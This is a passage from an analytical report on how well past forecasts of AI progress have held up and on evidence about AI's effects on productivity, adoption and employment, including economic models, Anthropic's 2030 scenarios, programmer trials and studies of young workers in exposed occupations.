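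Pretraining invalidated that argument. A developer now pays for the enormous dataset once, and even a small firm can use the resulting model by typing a request. Hanson was right that deep learning wouldn't soon transform employment. However, he set no date for the bust, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because this boom looked to him like the earlier ones.

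### Forecasts that are only months old

In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours.

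Her first forecast now looks better than the correction, because METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, well inside her original range. This suggests that a forecaster who reacts strongly to one surprising model can easily overshoot. The comparison isn't exact, since METR used a new and harder set of tasks, and agents can do far more on some very precisely specified projects.

Anson Ho, the Epoch AI researcher who tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI in February, also predicted when it would do each one well enough for him to use the result.

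| Task | By the end of 2026 | Even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a publishable article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article into two publishing systems | 10% | Mid-2028 |

If the three tasks are independent, Ho's probabilities imply a 77% chance that AI will do none of them by the end of 2026, so that outcome would be weak evidence about his accuracy. AI may be able to publish an article earlier than he forecast. The task takes him about two hours, and he notes that METR found time horizons for visual computer use to be 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. Dividing 27 hours by 40 to 100 gives a computer-use horizon of 16 to 40 minutes. If that horizon has grown as fast as the one for software, doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach two hours between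 May and October 2027.

Ho expects to keep his job for a few years even after AI can do all three tasks, partly by managing several AIs at once.

### Is ability underestimated and displacement overestimated?

The best evidence that people underestimate AI's abilities comes from mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that over 1,000 researchers in a December 2024 survey expected this around 2054, and he gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem.

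Other forecasts of AI ability have been much more accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's 32 milestones against what AI could do by 2023 and judged the researchers "just right" overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the forecasts were 20 points too low.

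| Forecast | Subject | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' milestones (2016) | Ability | About right |
| Famous mathematics problem around 2050 (2023) | Ability | Far too slow |
| Benchmark scores for 2025 | Ability | Mostly close, otherwise too low |
| Expert panel's time horizon for 2026 | Ability | Probably too slow |
| Cotra's time horizon for 2026 | Ability | About right |
| Amodei on 90% of code (2025) | Ability and use | Too fast |
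| Hinton on radiologists (2016) | Displacement | Too fast |
| Frey and Osborne (2013), read as job losses | Displacement | Too fast so far |
| Little effect on jobs by 2026, from Todd and most forecasters | Displacement | Right |

The errors seem to depend on who is forecasting as well as on the subject. Researchers and superforecasters have tended to expect AI abilities later than they arrived, while company leaders have tended to expect them too early. Expertise may not help much in deciding whose forecasts to trust. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored its 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-run questions, and neither beat simple algorithms (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*). People have also underestimated how much AI would be used. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized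 revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

Of the displacement forecasts in the table, only Hinton's has clearly turned out to be an overestimate. People also remember dramatic predictions of job losses that failed, and forget the many dull forecasts that little would change.

A fair test would use forecasts collected before the results were known. If three-quarters of all misses really do go in the expected direction, a researcher would need about 23 independent misses on ability and 23 on displacement to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that pattern from chance at the usual 5% threshold. At least 16 of each 23 would have to go in the expected direction to meet that threshold. Metaculus will be able to score forecasts for several occupations for 2027, but a single recession could push nearly all of them in the same direction, and they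 would then count as little more than one case.

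## How AI ability would change output and employment

If AI could do most of an accountant's work next year, the economic effect would still depend on which tasks employers gave it, how much they saved, and what the accountants did instead. Economists use a task-based model, which treats each job as a set of tasks, to relate AI ability to output and employment.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of a nurse. AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help her write discharge instructions faster, which economists call augmentation. It can also order the ward's supplies by itself, which is automation. New tasks may appear too, such as checking how well an AI decides which patients to treat first. The nurse in this example keeps her job and spends more time talking to patients, but a hospital could also hire fewer nurses.

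The same AI ability can reduce or increase employment, depending partly on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI halves the time an analyst needs for a market report, and her firm halves the price. The firm then needs about 30% fewer hours of work if clients order 1.4 times as many reports (a price elasticity of demand of 0.5), and about 40% more if they order 2.8 times as many (an elasticity of 1.5).

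### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which he first circulated in 2024, relies on a result called Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on them

If a task accounts for 1% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1% more with the same workers and machines. Acemoglu took 19.9% of tasks as exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or speed them up considerably. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those tasks within ten years, at an average saving of about 15%. Multiplying the three numbers gives a 0.7% gain in output over the ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

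Each input is open to dispute. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where companies typically had to adapt a system to each task. Language models need much less adapting, so the figure is probably too low for office work. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* put exposure at 40% of labor income, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. Both estimates draw on the same researchers' ratings of what language models can do, so the difference comes mostly from the counting method.

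*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses the same formula with a larger saving. In its middle scenario, AI cuts the cost of the labor tasks it is used on by about 36%, or 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Labor earns 60% of income, so the figure comparable to Acemoglu's 15% is 0.6 × 0.45, or 27%.

Nobody has rated every task again for the models of late 2026, so the table uses Penn Wharton's 40% as a cautious substitute. It also assumes that using AI is now profitable for half of the exposed tasks.

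| Case | Tasks exposed | Share of those where AI is used | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 19.9% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Higher exposure | 40% | 23% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Higher exposure and profitability | 40% | 50% | 15% | 3.0% |
| Larger saving as well | 40% | 50% | 27% | 5.4% |
| All knowledge work, with AI used everywhere | 62% | 100% | 27% | 17% |

A gain of 5.4% over ten years would add about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which Korinek and colleagues put at 1% without AI. This gain is nearly eight times Acemoglu's figure but still far from explosive growth. The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula is accurate for small changes and a system with general knowledge-worker ability would probably save much more than 27%.

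*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more broadly that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. Faster research could be one of them, though leaving it out may matter little by 2030. Even in the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6%, because new ideas take decades to accumulate and research still needs physical work. They regard this as a likely lower bound, since research in their model doesn't improve AI itself.

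### When the remaining work limits output

An audit requires somebody to analyze the accounts and somebody to visit the warehouse and count the stock. Suppose each task costs $50, and AI cuts the cost of the analysis to $5. If every audit still needs the same amount of both, its total cost falls from $100 to $55, so a fixed budget buys about 1.8 times as many audits. Even if the analysis became free, the budget would buy only twice as many as before, because each stock count would still cost $50.

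The limit is less strict if extra analysis can partly replace visits. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the analysis costs a times what it used to and the visits cost b times, the cost of an audit compared with before is

(½a^(1−σ) + ½b^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if analysis is ten times cheaper | Output if analysis is free |
|---|---|---|
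| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |

Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 for the whole economy, though published estimates range from below one to above one. At 0.5, if an audit's cost is split evenly between analysis and warehouse visits, making the analysis ten times cheaper raises the visits' share of the cost from 50% to 76%. Further improvements in the analysis then help less and less, and people who can do the visits become more valuable.

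Quality can create a bottleneck too. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the idea to economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simple version, a product has ten steps and is worthless if any step goes wrong. If AI does nine of them and gets each right 90% of the time, all nine succeed 39% of the time. If AI improves to 99%, all nine succeed 91% of the time. A person who does the tenth step well then contributes more than twice as much, because her work is much less likely to be wasted.

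*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) adds that the order of the steps matters. Suppose AI is good at reading receipts and filling in a tax form, but an accountant is better at the step in between, deciding which expenses count. If she does that step, she has to check the AI's work before she starts and again at the end. If each check takes ten minutes and her own step takes five, she spends 25 minutes on the return. If the AI does all three steps and she checks only the final result, she saves time even if that check takes 15 minutes. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person does better. Demirer and colleagues found that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighboring ones. The same number of AI-suited steps saves less when they are scattered through a job, so a count of exposed tasks can be misleading.

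Economists disagree about whether bottlenecks would prevent very rapid growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which slowly improving tasks hold back growth even as AI automates both production and research. It also describes a model in which growth could accelerate without limit if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), human labor remains necessary even with unlimited computing if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated. That condition is very strict, and progress in robotics makes it harder to defend, although warehouses will still need people to visit them over the next few years.

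### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios for the United States in September 2026, after Acemoglu and other outside economists had commented on a draft. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. In their model, AI affects only the tasks of knowledge workers, who work in management, professional, sales and office occupations and hold 62% of jobs. It doesn't affect other workers' tasks because the model leaves out advances in robotics.

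The scenarios differ in what happens after mid-2026. They all start from the same estimate that, at that point, AI could affect 14% of all work and people used it on about 10% of that work.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
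| Share of AI-assisted work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of job searches in the other group, compared with one's own | 17% | 8% | 4% |

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in output over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
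| Employment in knowledge work since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Knowledge workers' wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

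Hulten's formula gives a productivity gain 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Greater ability accounts for a factor of 2.5, wider use for a factor of 3, and larger gains per task for a factor of 2.7. Output rises by more than productivity because companies also buy more machines and computing power to do the automated work. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI.

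Even in the extreme scenario, AI falls short of general knowledge-worker ability. It can affect about 80% of knowledge work, and people use it on a little under half. If AI could do all knowledge work by 2030 but people used it on only a fifth, it would be involved in about 12% of all work, the same as in the substantial scenario. A forecaster who is sure that general ability will arrive soon could therefore still reasonably expect the substantial scenario.

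### Why knowledge workers lose jobs in the model

When AI takes over some of a company's tasks, the company needs fewer knowledge workers at their current wage. If wages fell at once, the company might keep most of them. But Korinek and colleagues assume that wages close only half the gap to that lower level each year, so companies lay people off in the meantime. Cheaper designs and permits might lead to more building projects and more demand for construction workers. But those jobs are hard for a laid-off software engineer to get, so unemployment stays high while people try to switch.

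The 17.9% unemployment figure depends heavily on how quickly wages adjust. If wages are fully flexible, unemployment among knowledge workers in the extreme scenario is only 2.6%, but their wages are 42% lower than without AI. If wages adjust very slowly, unemployment reaches 24% and wages are 2.8% higher. Knowledge workers lose a great deal of income in either case.

If companies found it much harder to get chips, buildings and money, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher, and more of the gains would go to the owners of scarce equipment. In the main version, workers' total income hardly changes while capital income rises by 81%. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore knowledge workers' income to what it would have been without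 AI.

Anthropic acknowledges that some economists who read the draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Their doubt is justified, because the predicted decline follows largely from the model's assumed elasticity of 0.5, at which demand never rises enough to make up for the labor that AI saves. With an elasticity above one, employment could grow in occupations where AI mostly helps people rather than replacing them.

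Dividing workers into two groups is also very coarse. Anthropic's summary suggests nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into, but the technical paper counts health professionals, including registered nurses, as knowledge workers. The model doesn't track individuals, so a 55-year-old lawyer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage immediately.

Other economists consider the extreme scenario implausible. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes an essay by Ben Moll and Alex Imas that rejects forecasts of double-digit growth over the next decade. They calculate that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would require growth of 16.6% a year, which would make the world 100 times richer in 30 years. Moll argues that such growth would require, among other things, that automation spread far faster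 than it ever has and that people keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap. His argument is strongest against growth that lasts for decades. Anthropic's scenarios end in 2030, so a brief burst of 15% growth wouldn't have to meet all of his conditions for as long.

### Why employers may not use what AI can do

Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, told NPR (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026) that amazing abilities have no economic effect if nobody uses them. His model takes the rate of use as given and doesn't explain it. An employer deciding whether to hand over a task could compare the cost of a person, H, with the full cost of using AI:

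R + V + (1 − p)H + qL < H

R is the cost of running the AI and V is the cost of checking its work. With probability 1 − p, the work is unusable and a person has to redo it. With probability q, a serious error that a person would have avoided gets past the check and costs L. The table uses invented numbers to show how the costs compare for a four-hour task that costs $240 when a person does it.

| Cost per task | Fairly reliable AI | Very reliable AI |
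|---|---|---|
| Running the AI | $20 | $20 |
| Checking the work | $60 | $30 |
| Redoing failures (20% or 5% of tasks) | $48 | $12 |
| Serious errors of $10,000 each (1% or 0.2% of tasks) | $100 | $20 |
| Total | $228 | $82 |

The first system produces usable work 80% of the time but saves the employer only 5%, while the second saves 66%. A fairly small improvement in ability can therefore greatly change how much employers use AI, which is one reason to be careful about assuming that slow adoption will continue.

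Running costs should fall fastest, because the price of a given level of ability has been dropping quickly. The newest models may still be expensive on long projects, but an employer who waits a year or two can usually get the same work for much less.

Checking an AI's work takes less effort only when people have good reason to trust the system, as Epoch AI's staff do with basic charts, or when mistakes are easy to see. Legal opinions are harder to check, because making sure that an AI hasn't overlooked a precedent may require repeating much of the research. In law, the effort of checking could therefore fall years after the quality of the work has improved.

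More capable AI also removes some, but not all, of the need to reorganize a company. Demirer and colleagues' model implies that the largest savings may come from giving an AI a whole chain of steps, which can mean changing several people's jobs at once. They found that better AI can lower returns for a while before the gains arrive. Managers also have to decide which files the AI may open and who is responsible for its work, however capable it is.

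Liability becomes less of an obstacle as AI improves, because better systems make fewer expensive errors and insurers can price the remaining risk once they have a few years of records. But a law that requires a licensed person's signature stays in force however good the AI becomes. Legislators could change it, but the professions that would lose work have good reason to resist. Even with such a law, a licensed accountant might sign many times as many returns as she does now, which would displace most of her colleagues.

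Customers' preference for human workers is probably the barrier that greater AI ability weakens least. Some clients insist on a person because they expect better work, and they may change their minds when an AI does better. Others want somebody who knows them or somebody they can blame. A couple negotiating a divorce may want a human mediator even if they believe an AI would suggest a fairer settlement. As AI makes other services cheaper, these clients will also have more money to pay for a person.

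## What has happened in workplaces so far

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of employees use it. Nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's annual survey said their organization uses AI regularly (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). The surveys cover different groups and define use differently.

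| Survey | Respondents | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | Businesses of all sizes | AI in any business function | 25% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | Employees | A few times a year or more | 53% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | Employees | A few times a week or more | 32% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | Employees | Daily | 16% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Mostly executives and managers | Regular use in at least one function | 89% |

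Most businesses are small, and small businesses use AI less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, which partly explains McKinsey's much higher figure. The Census Bureau's older figures aren't comparable with its current ones because, until November 2025, it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026).

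Employees also use AI without their employer's help. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) reports that in a late 2024 survey of Danish workers, about 40% of those whose employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided tools or training had used a chatbot at work. Much workplace use is light. Gallup's 53% includes people who use a chatbot a few times a year, and daily use ranges from 44% in technology to 8% in the industry that uses it least. Open Magazine's *AI Could Put 24 Million Jobs at Risk in Five Years* (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan Wealth Management estimate that AI assists only 6% of US work hours.

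Profits have changed less than AI use. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier, though 80% of those who use AI in their own work said it had made them more productive. Workers can become more productive without raising profits. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, which may be useful but doesn't reduce the payroll. AI also costs money to run, and a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said their organization had limited its use for that reason. People may also be wrong about their own productivity.

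### Trials with programmers

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, programmers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

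The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew the projects well. Only 44% of the programmers had used that editor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not apply to other settings or later models.

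A follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same programmers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

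METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 80% on the other three. If she keeps those three out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of 5%, although AI would save her 27.5% across all ten.

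Nobody knows how large the bias was. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found a 20% speed-up under assumptions deliberately favorable to AI. Timing tasks is also becoming a poor measure, because programmers now start an agent on one task and work on another while they wait. METR is redesigning the experiment. The existing results are good evidence that AI helped programmers more in late 2025 than early in the year, but they aren't good evidence of how much it helps now.

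Larger studies count output instead of hours. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, three companies gave a random subset of their programmers an assistant that suggests code. Across 4,867 programmers, those using it completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can mislead because a programmer can complete more tasks by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

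In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers from the first draft of their code to the finished product. They compared programmers who started using AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. The number of code changes rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once programmers also had interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents. But software releases rose by only 20%, according to Quartz (2026). App stores received moderately more new apps, and total use of apps didn't rise.

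Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code, which is the kind of bottleneck economists' models predict. Their findings are also a reason to distrust productivity estimates like Kwa's, which are based on how much code Anthropic's researchers merge.

### Trials in customer service

Outside programming, the best field evidence comes from customer service, where companies can count the chats each worker handles. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that support agents resolved about 15% more issues an hour when software suggested replies. The least experienced agents gained most, since the suggestions let them use experts' phrasing. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, reports that such help can disrupt the routines of the best performers, who have to read suggestions they don't need.

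Alibaba has also tested a system that conducts the chat itself. The trial in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) covered 647 randomly selected workers and 680,676 chats over 17 days in August 2024. Workers with access to the system supervised it on suitable chats and handled the rest themselves. Alibaba gave the system to all its workers the day after the trial ended.

Customer service workers answer many short, similar requests, so these trials are weak evidence about auditors or research managers. The programming trials cover longer and more varied work, but AI companies have concentrated their training on programming.

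### Two very large rewrites

Engineers reported much bigger time savings on individual projects in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in a new programming language. One engineer supervising Claude converted its roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days. They averaged almost 50,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could read carefully.

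GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Both projects suited AI unusually well. The old program defines what the new one has to do, so engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. They can't do this on most projects, because most clients don't provide a working version of what they want.

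The rewrites show that one engineer with AI can now manage a project of this size. They don't show how much AI typically saves, because nobody did the same job without it and engineers seldom write about the rewrites they abandoned. GitHub, which sells Copilot, and Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, also have a commercial interest in AI coding. It will take a few years of maintenance to find out whether the new code is as easy to repair as code that people wrote and understood. Without AI, the companies might never have paid for these rewrites, in which case AI didn't replace anyone's work.

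### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most-discussed evidence of displacement concerns Americans aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for roughly one in six American workers. They compare young people in occupations such as customer service, where AI could do many of the tasks, with people of the same age in less exposed occupations.

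Their latest update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), covers the period to June 2026. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and that date, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Together these changes produce the 19% gap (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group, so it does not mean that AI eliminated 19% of these jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

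Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Young workers also fared worse in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers fared better in jobs that depend on practice. This pattern is consistent with language models replacing what graduates learn in college, but doesn't prove it on its own.

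Critics have offered several other explanations, which Fortune (2026) summarizes. Google economists blamed higher interest rates, and others blamed remote work or technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these as follows:

- **Interest rates:** The gap remained after they adjusted for how sensitive occupations were to rate increases, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked.
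- **Over-hiring:** The gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations. Exposed young workers had also already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline was more than a correction.
- **Remote work:** Adjusting for it didn't remove the gap either.

The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the divergence began before many people used generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some estimates adjust for each firm's overall hiring, because otherwise a bad year at a few large employers of graduates could look like an effect of AI. Those estimates became more sensitive to how the researchers set up the calculation after they improved their data processing. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

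### The same decline in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard can observe whether an employer actually uses AI, which most American studies have to guess. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, lawyers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared changes in pay and hours between chatbot users and similar workers who didn't use chatbots.

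Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average difference was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2% in either direction. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day. But about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking its output. Users were also more likely to have moved to a different occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'.

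Employment declined among young Danes in exposed occupations, as it did in the United States. But the decline was no greater at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at those that hadn't. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the decline should have been greater at the workplaces that adopted them. This is the best evidence that something other than AI caused at least part of the American gap.

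The Danish study has two main weaknesses. It compares workplaces, so it would miss AI's effect on a translation agency that doesn't use AI but stops hiring because its clients now use chatbots. Its records also end in December 2024, when the best AI agents could manage only short tasks. The early end date doesn't fully explain the difference between the countries, however, because the American gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, before most of the recent improvement in agents.

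SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed occupations in the United States and Britain. Those researchers date the start of the declines to 2022, which is early for an effect of ChatGPT, released on November 30 of that year. More studies of the same occupations and years won't settle the cause if they, too, lack data on which employers use AI. A comparison like the Danish one that runs through 2026 would be much more informative.

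### Layoffs and employers' expectations

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg points out that this count misses jobs a company never advertises and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway, since blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming weak sales. A separate monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas peaked at 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October, while AI kept improving.

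Using its model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. It also estimates that construction employment linked to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

More employers have expected AI to shrink their workforce than have reported that it did. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents thought AI would reduce their organization's workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had, and 8% reported an increase. The share expecting cuts has since risen to 39%. By contrast, businesses underestimated their use of AI. The Census Bureau's figure for AI use, 25%, is 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted six months before.

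The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), published on December 3, collects expectations from more than 1,500 employers in 55 economies. They expect economic, demographic and technological trends to create 217 million jobs and displace 128 million by 2032. They think AI will be the largest single cause of both, with a net gain of 0.4 million jobs. World employment is about 1.5 billion by the report's figures, so that gain is effectively zero. These are survey projections, so they don't show whether AI has created or displaced any jobs so far. Large employers may know their own plans for next year fairly well, but they have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2032.

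### What steady employment reveals about ability

Total American employment is barely changing. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. National figures could hide a substantial effect on a small group. If workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations would normally hold 3% of the country's 160 million jobs, then even a 19% gap made up entirely of lost jobs would amount to about 900,000 jobs over 43 months, or 21,000 a month. The government's latest revision to its September and October figures was larger, at 78,000 for the two months combined.

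Companies can also shrink without dismissing anyone. If a firm has 1,000 employees and 120 leave each year, it can cut its workforce by 5% by hiring 70 people instead of 120. Hiring then falls by 42%, and graduates looking for their first job suffer most. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management expects much of the adjustment to AI to happen this way.

Layoffs may come later. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically waited for economic downturns to make the layoffs that automation allows. A recession could therefore eliminate many jobs at once, even if AI improved no faster that year than the year before.

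Steady employment is evidence against the claim that AI systems able to replace most knowledge workers cheaply have been on sale for several years. If they had been, some employers would have used them by now, and their competitors would have had to follow. Steady employment is much weaker evidence about systems released in the past few months, which most companies have barely tried. It also doesn't show whether AI is unable to do a job or does part of it very well. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 approved AI products for medical imaging, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), but radiologists are still in short supply.

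A fall in employment would also be hard to interpret. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts layoffs, said in April that the money for some jobs is going to AI whether or not AI is doing the work. A company that lays off analysts to pay for data centers has displaced them, even if no AI system can do their work.
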